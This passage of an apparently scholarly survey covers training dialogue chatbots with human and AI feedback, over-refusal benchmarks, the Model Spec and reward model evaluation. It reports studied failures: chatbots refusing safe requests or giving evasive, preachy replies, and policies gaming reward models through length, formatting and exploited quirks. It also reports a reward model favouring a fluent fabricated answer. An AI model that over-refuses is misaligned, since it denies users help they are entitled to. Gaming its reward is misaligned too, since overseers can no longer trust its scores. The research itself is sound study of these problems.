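Bai and colleagues trained a series of reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, changing the mixture in steps of 10% from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so these models had learned preferences that were consistently wrong for the other kind. Replies that give users what they asked for tend to win in the helpfulness data and lose in the harmlessness data.

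A single reward model could still learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness from mixed data. The team tentatively suggests that the model first sorts requests into ordinary and harmful ones, then scores each group by a different standard. Larger models seemed to do this better. In one test, when the team raised the weight on the harmlessness part of the training loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model and by only 1.5% for the largest.

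The conflict also appeared in the trained chatbots. When raters judged only helpfulness, they preferred chatbots trained only for helpfulness, but those chatbots were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Glaese and colleagues found the same pattern by removing parts of Sparrow's training. When they rewarded only what raters preferred, the chatbot became much more popular but broke more rules. Adding either adversarial conversations or the rule reward to its training reduced the violations. Adding both reduced them most, and raters still clearly preferred the result to a chatbot that had only been given a prompt. DeepMind and Anthropic used different raters, rules and starting models, so the conflict is unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

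Too much training on harmlessness caused a different failure. Early in Anthropic's project, many chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. By adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness training, the researchers could produce a chatbot that avoided almost every sensitive subject or one that almost always engaged. Their later chatbot was inconsistent. It refused to say who the most beautiful person was, saying that an AI has no opinions about beauty, but fully answered a question about whether people with mental illness are crazy.

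### Why the chatbots never learned to decline well

Bai and colleagues traced part of this failure to their decision to have raters pick the more harmful reply. Suppose a rater asks how to break into a house. One reply lists tools, and the other is "I can't answer that." The rater picks the list, so training correctly treats the refusal as the better reply, but the conversation continues from the list. At the next turn, the assistant is already helping with a burglary, and the rater is probably choosing between two harmful replies.

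Data like these show a reward model what to avoid, but contain few cases in which people preferred a thoughtful refusal to a curt one. They therefore give the model little basis for scoring an explanation of the danger above a flat refusal. Flat refusals are also easy to learn, because the policy only has to recognise a harmful request and produce a stock sentence. Being helpful takes much more skill, so harmlessness improved first. By the end of training, the chatbot's scores on harmful prompts were at the extreme upper end of the range in the human comparisons, while its scores on ordinary requests were still well within that range.

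The team wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it. In early trials, it had asked raters to provoke harmful replies and then choose the least harmful one. Some raters found this confusing and made mistakes, but the team planned to try it again with clearer instructions. Meanwhile, the team used a larger share of ordinary requests in reinforcement learning, which partly solved the problem.

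Some of the conflict therefore came from how Anthropic collected its data, and better data could remove that part. The rest is harder to remove, because a person who wants instructions for making a weapon will find any safe reply less helpful than the instructions, even if the chatbot declines gracefully.

### How well Sparrow kept its rules

The full version of Sparrow chose the best of eight drafts for each reply. Raters tried to make it break a particular rule, out of 18, in each conversation, and succeeded in 8% of conversations. It did better than the prompted chatbot on most rules, but not on those against stereotypes, subtle bias, insults, medical advice and legal advice.

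Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons for these failures. Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support medical advice or a stereotype, partly because its searches included forums. Many of the raters who chose the best reply had never worked on the rule tasks and may have rewarded violations without knowing it. The researchers also limited upsetting material, which left less data for some rules. A shortage of data fits only some of the five failures. The rules on stereotypes, subtle bias and insults had just 515 to 562 ratings each, but medical advice had 1,168 and legal advice 1,022, both more than the rule on staying on topic. The rule against threats had only 517 ratings but is not among the failures. For medical and legal advice, persuasive search results seem a more likely cause.

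On factual questions, raters judged 78% of Sparrow's replies with evidence to be both plausible and supported by that evidence, compared with 61% for a prompted chatbot that always searched and 70% for one that chose when to search. Sparrow's decisions about whether a reply needed evidence matched the raters' about 90% of the time. A supported reply can still be false if the source is wrong, so the researchers also checked 100 ordinary conversations against outside sources. They judged around 80% of Sparrow's factual answers to be true or mostly true. Users in those conversations weren't trying to cause errors, and the researchers say errors are easy to find for anyone who tries.

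The rules also missed harms that no single conversation reveals. A chatbot could obey the rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists. To look for such patterns, the team used questions about people from different social groups. Some questions didn't give enough information to answer them, so the right reply was "I don't know". Reinforcement learning made the chatbot less willing to abstain, which is useful when a question can be answered, but its accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 65%. Its wrong guesses tended to follow stereotypes.

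### Constitutional AI: a model judges the harm

Anthropic's researchers concluded that raters in their earlier work had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the chatbots had learned to be evasive as a result. In their next attempt, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), they replaced human judgements of harm with a model's judgements, called AI feedback. People influenced harmlessness mainly through a short list of written principles, the "constitution".

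The method has two stages. In the first, a chatbot trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request. The researchers then prompt it to criticise its answer using one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and to rewrite the answer. In one example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The chatbot first recommends an app, then notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and advises against it in the revision. The chatbot repeats this process until it has produced four revisions per request. A fresh language model then learns to imitate the revised answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

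The second stage follows the usual RLHF loop, except that a model judges harmlessness. The newly trained chatbot writes two replies to each harmful request, and another model answers a multiple-choice question about which better fits a principle. The researchers recorded each answer as probabilities, such as 70–30, rather than as an outright win for one reply. They collected 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. They then trained a reward model on the combined data and used it to train the chatbot with reinforcement learning.

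The researchers also had the judge reason step by step before answering. This made its verdicts almost completely certain, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme replies. They fixed this by keeping the probabilities the judge gave each reply between 40% and 60%, so it still favored the same reply but with much less confidence.

Human testers rated the resulting chatbots as less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human feedback. The new chatbots almost never evaded a question and usually explained their objections. But training them for too long brought back a version of the therapy problem, as they became too harsh with users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful requests. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory replies, which seemed to help, though they give no measurements.

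The researchers told their testers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, but the raters whose choices had trained the older kind of chatbot had no such instruction. The older chatbots were therefore judged by a standard they had not been trained to meet, which favours the new method for a reason that has little to do with AI feedback. Part of the improvement may come from this change in standard. Anthropic might have achieved some of it by giving human raters the new instruction and collecting the comparisons again, although that would have been slower and more expensive.

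People still supplied all the helpfulness comparisons, and the chatbot that criticised and revised its own answers had learned from human feedback to follow instructions.

### Over-refusal and safe partial answers

Researchers use the term over-refusal for a chatbot declining a safe request. Röttger and colleagues (2023) built XSTest, a test for over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 prompts that are dangerous. One of the safe prompts asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its default instructions, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright. In a larger test called OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models and found that those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more safe ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests, so these results don't show how often today's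 chatbots refuse.

A filter can screen out harmful requests before they reach a chatbot, so that the chatbot doesn't have to be trained to refuse them. Bai and colleagues based such filters on how far a prompt's internal representation lay from those of ordinary requests. With no harmful examples to learn from, their best filter ranked a harmful prompt as stranger than an ordinary one about 85% of the time, and with ten examples a filter reached 94%. But such a filter will also catch innocent requests that are unusual, so the system as a whole still over-refuses even if the chatbot doesn't.

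OpenAI returned to written rules in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first decided which kinds of request call for an answer, a brief refusal or a sympathetic one. A language model then checked each reply for simple features, such as whether it apologised, lectured the user or gave away forbidden information. The reward was a weighted sum of these checks plus the score from a reward model for helpfulness. On a measure that penalises both unsafe answers and needless refusals, this method scored 97.1, and training on human feedback scored 91.7. OpenAI's checks describe what a good refusal looks like, which models had not learned from Anthropic's first dataset. Most of Sparrow's harm rules described what to avoid, although those on medical and legal advice also told it to suggest asking a doctor or a lawyer.

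All these methods still depend on sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. That works badly for a question that could come from a student or a poisoner. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, moved the judgement from the request to the reply. The chatbot should give as much help as it safely can, which may mean explaining a general principle and leaving out the quantities. The reward is

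reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe partial answer scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. If the two scores were added, the dangerous answer would earn 1 and the refusal 1.1, so the chatbot would have little reason to prefer one to the other. Multiplying makes help worthless when it is unsafe, and makes a safe reply nearly worthless when it doesn't help.

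OpenAI used this training in GPT-5 and reported that it improved both safety and helpfulness over its earlier approach, particularly on questions whose answers could be used innocently or harmfully. But partial answers can still be risky, since someone could ask for a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking piece at a time. A reward that scores one reply at a time will miss this unless the judge also considers the earlier conversation.

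### OpenAI's Model Spec

Raters, graders and rule-writers all need some statement of what the developer wants. OpenAI publishes its statement as the Model Spec, and the document's treatment of refusals has changed. OpenAI intended an earlier version to list every reason for a model to refuse a request. In that version, OpenAI also endorsed "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore and debate with AI without arbitrary restrictions.

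OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version, which relies more on judgement. OpenAI's reason is that models now take more consequential actions and will meet situations that their instructions don't cover. The new version organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

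Under this arrangement, avoiding harm takes priority at the boundaries, whatever the user wants. Elsewhere the model has to weigh helpfulness against harm. Examples could show it how, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new ones are too easy. Several considerations in them all support the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do in a difficult case. An example can only show how to trade helpfulness against harm if being helpful and avoiding harm call for different answers. Mowshowitz otherwise finds the new version much like the old one, which he considers solid.

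Models also have to be trained to follow a specification. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully behave as the new version of its specification describes and is looking for training methods that would help, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The report also compares OpenAI's approach to Anthropic's constitution.

### Who decides what counts as harm

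An obvious objection to all this work is that "harmless" just means whatever the raters or rule-writers decided, and the details of the projects support it. Anthropic's main raters were American gig workers. Sparrow's were British residents with English as a first language and a university degree, and 81% of them were white. Constitutional AI's researchers say they chose its 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

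Constitutional AI also shows that results can depend heavily on how harmlessness is defined. In Anthropic's first project, chatbots trained to be both helpful and harmless scored as much less harmful than chatbots trained only to be helpful. The gap was much smaller when testers had a one-sentence instruction to prefer engagement to evasion. The researchers think the instruction narrowed the gap by lowering the scores of the evasive chatbots and raising those of the helpful ones.

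*Constitutional AI* replies that nobody can deploy a general AI system without choosing some principles for it, even if they stay hidden. If developers refuse to define harm, the choice falls to whichever raters happen to be working, and the result is tens of thousands of comparisons that nobody can read through and summarise. People can at least read and dispute principles written in sixteen sentences. This is a good argument for writing the principles down, but it doesn't show that the company should write them.

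A second reply is that the judgements are less arbitrary than the objection suggests. Sparrow's raters agreed more about specific harms than about harm in general, so some of the disagreement about the general question came from its vagueness. Some also comes from mistakes. Glaese and colleagues reproduce a discussion among themselves about a conversation in which a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. One researcher thought Sparrow had assumed that the user was a woman, but withdrew the complaint after a colleague pointed out that it hadn't. Another noticed that Sparrow had described itself as "clearly not a male", although it has no gender. But raters still agreed poorly on the subtler rules, such as the one on bias, perhaps because their values differ.

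Others would involve more people in these decisions. Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a public set of comparisons, governed so that more of society had a say. Under the existing arrangement, they noted, private companies decide out of public view and answer to people with a financial interest. Glaese and colleagues wanted users and affected groups to help write the rules, and noted that judging each rule separately lets developers change a rule's weight later without collecting the judgements again. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents publishing the Model Spec as a way for more people to understand and help shape AI. Publication makes criticism like Mowshowitz's possible, but OpenAI still decides how to respond.

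Control matters because the training works as well for bad rules as for good ones. Both 2022 teams warned of this, and Bai and colleagues mentioned censorship and misinformation as possible uses. They also described an accident in early work on GPT-2, when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The model still wrote natural English but had learned to make it as negative as it could.

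## How reward models for dialogue are tested

Most faults in a reward model are hard to see because it outputs only numbers and nobody knows what the right numbers are. A reversed sign is an exception, since it becomes obvious once the policy generates text. Researchers check whether the scores predict raters' choices on comparisons kept out of training (accuracy), whether the predicted percentages match how often raters make those choices (calibration), and whether the scores agree with a standard that did not come from the raters. The most direct test is to train a policy on the reward model and judge the policy, but each test requires a full training run.

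### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

No reward model can reach 100% accuracy, because raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, a model that always picks A is still wrong 40% of the time. Accuracy also can't reveal mistakes that raters share. If they tend to choose replies with broken links, a reward model that favours those replies will have high accuracy.

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on which replies are in the test. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on three sets of comparisons. It was right 74% of the time on replies from their initial chatbot, 70% on replies that an earlier reward model had selected as the best of several, and 67% on replies from chatbots trained with RLHF. Accuracy also fell steadily when they kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a rising threshold.

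They gave three reasons: telling two good replies apart takes more skill, the training data contained few very good replies, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. Preferences between replies with similar scores should be hard to predict, so the third is not a fault in the model. The other two matter because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high-scoring replies, where the reward model is least reliable.

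### Calibration

To test calibration, researchers group pairs of replies by the gap between their scores and count how often raters chose the higher-scored reply. For a gap of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time. The reward model is under-confident if they chose it more often than predicted, such as 80% of the time, and over-confident if they chose it less often, such as 65%. Bai and colleagues set aside 35% of their data for this test, instead of the usual 5%, to get better statistics. A reward model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident.

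Calibration matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order. If the scores are calibrated and a policy's new replies score 1 point higher than its old ones, raters should prefer the new replies about 73% of the time. The researchers trusted such predictions only within the range of scores they had tested, and the predictions were too optimistic for heavily trained policies.

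A calibrated reward model can still be useless. For example, a model that gives every reply a score of 0 predicts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if the pairs are in random order. Calibration is also of little help in explaining why raters are split. A reply that half of them love and half hate can get the same score as one that everybody finds tolerable. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single output with a small network that generates many possible scores for each reply. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, these scores tended to form more distinct clusters where people disagreed more.

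### The helpful, honest, harmless test

Accuracy and calibration both treat the raters' choices as correct. For a check that didn't depend on those choices, Bai and colleagues used comparisons that Anthropic researchers had put together for an earlier project to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their reward model picked the right reply 86% of the time, while Google researchers had reported an average human score of 75%. It also gave lower scores to chatbot replies that other researchers had labelled harmful in a separate dataset. The raters had evidently taught it much of what Anthropic intended.

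But the reward model was confidently wrong on three of the comparisons, all of them failures of honesty. In the worst, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. The reward model strongly preferred the other reply, in which the assistant claims to have done the search, names a government website and explains the Electoral College in fluent detail. That reply says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs at least 250 votes, but the correct numbers are 538 and 270.

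The researchers think the reward model failed because it had been trained only on replies written by models, while people had written the bad reply. It may never have been trained on a falsehood this polished. The failure could still do harm, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well, including kinds of reply that were missing from the comparisons.

More generally, raters who don't check facts reward replies that merely seem helpful. Detail, confidence and a named source usually give that impression, so a false answer with all three can be rated above "I don't know". Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would strengthen the reward model's preference for such answers. Raters need some way to check claims, such as the search results that Sparrow's raters saw.

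### Public benchmarks

These tests used Anthropic's own data, so other developers' results were hard to compare with them. In 2024 the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench*, a public test and leaderboard. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a better reply and a worse one, so random guessing scores 50%. The worse reply usually has a verifiable fault, such as a bug or a factual error. In the hardest chat items, the worse reply may look excellent but answer a slightly different prompt. The safety items include requests that a chatbot should refuse and requests that only look dangerous.

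RewardBench soon became too easy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias, lists a reward model that scored 95%. It also notes that the developers of Skywork-Reward, another leading model, removed 4,957 training pairs from a later version because the pairs overlapped with RewardBench prompts. A high score may therefore partly reflect training on the test questions.

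*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished and taken from real conversations with chatbots. Most questions have one right reply and three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25% of them right. A reward model that ranks the right reply above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would get only 73% of these questions right. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

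| Category | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong replies | Score of the top model in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain errors, some of them deliberate | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | They reach the wrong answer | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should decline | 96.7% |
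| Focus | 495 | They drift off topic | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are right | 81.2% |

The overall score is the plain average of the six category scores, so each question in the smaller ties category counts nearly five times as much as one in the focus category. One example from the ties category is "Name a colour of the rainbow." The reward model should score every correct colour above every incorrect one, and by a wider margin than it leaves between the correct ones. If red scores 3, green 1 and beige 0.5, the order is acceptable, but the gap between red and green is too wide compared with the gap between green and beige. Training on these scores would teach a chatbot to favour red over green much more strongly than green over beige.

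The top model in the table, Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%. It is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 8 billion parameters, and *Human-AI Curation Synergy* attributes its success to careful selection of 26 million training pairs. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report 85.0% for a language model that judges replies using rubrics, checklists and code tools, which it opens as needed. With extra material for individual questions, it reached 86.0%. Most of the leading models in 2025 scored lowest on precise instructions. Many reward models also had difficulty with maths, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 89.8% on it.

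The order of the replies can sway judges that read them all in one prompt. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal answers, therefore shows such judges each pair in both orders and averages the results.

Other benchmarks measure agreement with human preferences instead of correctness, and a judge can do well on one and poorly on the other. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs from RewardBench 2 and on a collection of human preferences. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.0% on RewardBench 2 and 62.7% on the human preferences, while Qwen3-14B, a much weaker model, scored 87.9% and 65.2%. The low scores on human preferences may reflect disagreement among people as much as weakness in the judges.

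### Safety and longer conversations

In the safety category of RewardBench 2, the right reply to each question is a refusal and the three wrong ones are compliant, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would score close to 100%. The original RewardBench is better in this respect because it also includes safe requests that should be answered.

The answer key can also be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from exam design to look for faulty questions, and flags six in this category. In one, the user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The reply marked correct refuses on copyright grounds, while one marked wrong supplies a short piece of fan fiction. The auditors thought the refusal was unnecessary.

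Safety scores can fall sharply while other scores improve, and developers who look only at the average could miss this. *VERA* (2026) describes a way to adapt judges using general preference data, without special safety training. The adapted judges did better than the originals in all five other categories of RewardBench 2, but on safety, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter judge fell from 81% to 50%, and that of the 14-billion-parameter judge fell from 81% to 57%.

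Conversations with many turns get less attention. The accuracy of Bai and colleagues' reward models fell slightly after the first exchange and then hardly changed. But both replies in each pair followed the same conversation, so the test covered only the latest reply. According to *MUSIC* (2025), a widely used training set still consists mostly of single-turn pairs and longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. Such data can't show that a clarifying question, which looks less helpful than an immediate answer, led to a better result three turns later.

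Tests of chatbots suggest that this gap matters. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a chatbot's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to an equivalent single message, and finds that ability in longer conversations is distinct from ability in single exchanges. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on counselling dialogues that span several sessions.

It is also hard to judge whether a reply follows instructions spread over a conversation. Chen and colleagues report results on IF-RewardBench, which measures how well a judge ranks replies by whether they follow instructions. The score is the share of reply pairs the judge puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so a score of 0 is no better than chance.

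| Judge | Single turn | Several turns | Developer's standing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, but here it ordered only about 52% of pairs correctly when the instructions came from the developer, so strong results on one benchmark do not guarantee competence on another. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses eight test suites, including one for safety.

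### Whether a higher score gives a better policy

Developers use benchmarks to choose a reward model without training a policy on every candidate. This works well for best-of-N selection, where a chatbot writes several replies and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, Ai2's chatbot, write 16 replies to each question in seven tests of maths, code, factual knowledge and other skills. They scored 113 reward models by the quality of their picks. The correlation between these scores and the models' RewardBench 2 scores was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores made better picks in maths and code. These results are not very surprising, since the benchmarks and best-of-N selection both involve picking a good reply from a short list.

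With reinforcement learning, by contrast, RewardBench 2 scores above a modest level did little to predict which reward model would train the best policy. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same chatbot, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, with each of 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 average that the chatbot reached with DPO.

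Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than the others when used in reinforcement learning. These models started from a different language model than the policy did, or were trained on comparisons whose prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap, and other benchmarks predicted the results of reinforcement learning just as poorly. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself.

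Razin and colleagues (2025) studied another factor that accuracy misses, the spread of the scores. Suppose one reward model scores three of the policy's replies 3, 2 and 1, and another scores them 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99. Both rank the replies in the same order, so their accuracy is identical, but the second gives the policy a much weaker training signal.

An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), is even less favourable. It reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after training. It proposed a larger benchmark of 18,593 prompts and checked its scores against the quality of trained policies. Lai and colleagues point out that those policies were trained with DPO on fixed data, so the check doesn't show what happens when a policy keeps producing new replies.

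Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. They used each judge to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but on outside tests the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

The judges' written reasons suggest why, since a judge can pick the better reply for an unsound reason. In one of the paper's examples, a user who froze during a presentation gets one sympathetic reply and one cold, clinical reply. A judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but its stated reason is that the bullet points make it easier to read. A policy trained with this judge could earn rewards by adding bullet points to unsympathetic replies. On RewardBench 2, 37% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons,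 compared with 20% of Qwen3-14B's.

Across all the judges used for training, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policies, depending on the benchmark. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. The contrast is probably exaggerated. The judges' accuracy varied little, from about 73% to 76% on one benchmark, which makes a strong correlation harder to find. In addition, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges against them. But training a 14-billion-parameter judge to give sound reasons did help. The policy trained with it averaged 61.7 over eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts.

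How strong the link appears also depends on how researchers measure it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares rankings of reward models on three benchmarks with rankings of the policies trained with those models. Its own benchmark scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, but 0.37 on ordinary rank correlation. Another benchmark scored 0.66 on the first measure, even though its rank correlation was almost zero, at 0.03.

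### Length and style

Raters often prefer longer and more neatly formatted replies, sometimes for good reason. A network can detect length and formatting much more easily than a subtle error, so a reward model can predict many of the raters' choices without learning much about content. An ordinary benchmark won't reveal this if its better replies also tend to be longer or tidier.

RM-Bench tests whether reward models can distinguish correctness from polish. Its 1,327 prompts cover chat, code, maths and safety, and its harder comparisons pair a plain, correct reply with a more polished one that contains an error. Chen and colleagues report scores of 73.1% for GPT-4o as a judge and 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2. Reward models can therefore learn to favour correctness over polish when comparing two finished replies.

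*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer and longer replies. With a 72-billion-parameter one, reply length stayed much more stable, and the policy did best on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, even after a correction for style. It also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition, while its results on code hardly changed. Across the reward models, RewardBench scores gave some indication of quality, but how easily the policy could exploit a reward model mattered more.

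## Training a dialogue agent against a reward model, and training it too far

A reward model that ranks finished replies well can still train a bad policy, because training pushes the policy towards replies unlike any that raters have judged.

### One reply at a time

In most RLHF for dialogue, an episode starts from a fixed conversation ending with the user's latest message. The policy writes one reply, token by token. The reward model scores the finished reply, and the episode ends before any user can answer. Each token is an action, but the policy receives a reward only for the last one.

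Bai and colleagues got 137,000 such conversations by removing the replies from their comparison data. They generated another 369,000 prompts with a language model, giving it about ten good examples at a time. In most runs, the policy's replies could be up to 128 tokens long.

The basic method for learning from these scores is the policy gradient:

change in weights ∝ (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(reply | conversation)

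The gradient points in the direction that makes this reply more likely. The baseline is the policy's usual reward, so training makes better-than-usual replies more likely and worse-than-usual ones less likely. A single score covers the whole reply, so training reinforces a clumsy phrase in a good answer as much as the useful parts. Such errors average out only over many replies.

Suppose a policy can give only two replies, A and B, with equal probability, and the reward model scores them 2 and 0. The average reward is 1. Each reply has an adjustable number, its logit, and the probabilities depend on the gap between the two logits. The average update raises A's logit by A's probability times A's advantage, 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and lowers B's logit by the same amount. With a step size of 1, A's probability rises to 73%. A second step raises it to 86%, and further steps bring it arbitrarily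 close to 100%.

A KL penalty changes where training settles. As in the objective behind DPO, the total reward is the score minus λ log(π(reply) / π₀(reply)), where λ is the penalty's weight and π₀ the starting model. Averaged over the policy's replies, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. With λ at 1, after the first step the penalty subtracts log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 from A's reward and adds 0.62 to B's. Training settles when the two total rewards are equal, with A's probability at 88%. With λ at 0.001, the policy would give reply A practically every time.

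Bai and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100 in their runs, so the penalty lowered the average reward by less than 0.1. When two replies' rewards differ by 0.1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is only about 52%. They suspected they could have left the penalty out.

Their algorithm, PPO, has a separate limit on how far the policy can move in response to one batch. It divides each token's new probability by its probability when the policy wrote the reply. Once this ratio has moved by 20% in the favoured direction, PPO removes the incentive to push it further. This lets engineers reuse the batch. Anthropic's later runs used each reply four times, which made training more stable.

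Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow with advantage actor-critic, a simpler algorithm in which a second network, the critic, estimates the baseline. A more elaborate alternative needed more computing and did not help significantly. Sparrow's reward added the preference score to the average of the rule scores, after rescaling each by its own running mean and spread. It also included small automatic rewards for valid and concise statements, and a KL penalty to stop the policy from collapsing into a single high-scoring reply.

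The larger difference was in the conversations. Anthropic's policy replied to conversations that other models had helped write, whereas Sparrow's policy also wrote the user's turns, a method called self-play. A conversation could begin with a question from a public collection, part of a rater's chat, or a hostile question from another language model. Depending on its prompt, the policy then wrote the next statement as a user turn, an agent turn or a search query. If the statement was valid and scored above a threshold, the extended conversation was stored so that a later episode could continue it, up to 12 statements. User statements earned only the preference reward, because the rules applied to the agent. Each statement was still a separate episode with its own score.

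### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues noticed that for much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Doubling the gain in score therefore took about four times the divergence.

Their explanation uses a series expansion around the starting policy. KL divergence is zero when the policy has not changed and positive after any change, so it has a minimum at the starting policy. For a small policy change of size δ, the divergence is therefore proportional to δ². The reward is unlikely to be at a maximum or minimum there, because nobody has yet optimised the starting policy for it, so it changes in proportion to δ. The change in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

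The two-reply policy behaves this way. Raising A's probability from 50% to 60% increases the average reward by 0.2 and produces a divergence of 0.020. Raising it to 70% instead doubles the gain to 0.4 and increases the divergence to 0.082.

The straight line fitted well enough that the researchers thought most of RLHF might consist of small changes, similar to sampling many replies from the starting model and keeping the best. They tentatively suggested using the line as a test. While results follow it, training may be concentrating the model on things it could already do, and if they depart from it, the model may be learning something new. Lines for models of different sizes were also roughly parallel, so researchers might be able to predict a large model's reward by training a small one, which takes less compute.

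They also guessed that the line might be a ceiling. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proved a ceiling of this shape for an idealised case. If the true quality of possible replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no policy with a KL divergence of K can raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). This ceiling applies to true quality, while Anthropic's line describes the reward model's score, which can stay on the line after quality has stopped improving.

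### The split-data test

The direct way to detect this is to save copies of the policy during training and have people compare them. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also used a cheaper test. They divided their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained the policy against one model and used the other only to score the results, so the scores came from a model the policy had not been trained to satisfy.

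The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. The policy had started to exploit quirks in the training reward model that the other lacked. The team repeated the test with policies and reward models of all seven sizes, and found that larger reward models were more robust to this exploitation. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly under the largest one.

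The test can miss a lot of over-optimisation because both halves of the data came from the same raters and the same kinds of conversation. The two reward models therefore probably shared many faults, and exploiting a shared fault raises both scores. The separation at 150,000 samples shows over-optimisation, but it could have started earlier, while the scores still agreed.

Raters compared saved copies of Anthropic's later policies. The policies had improved considerably during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

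### The curves of over-optimisation

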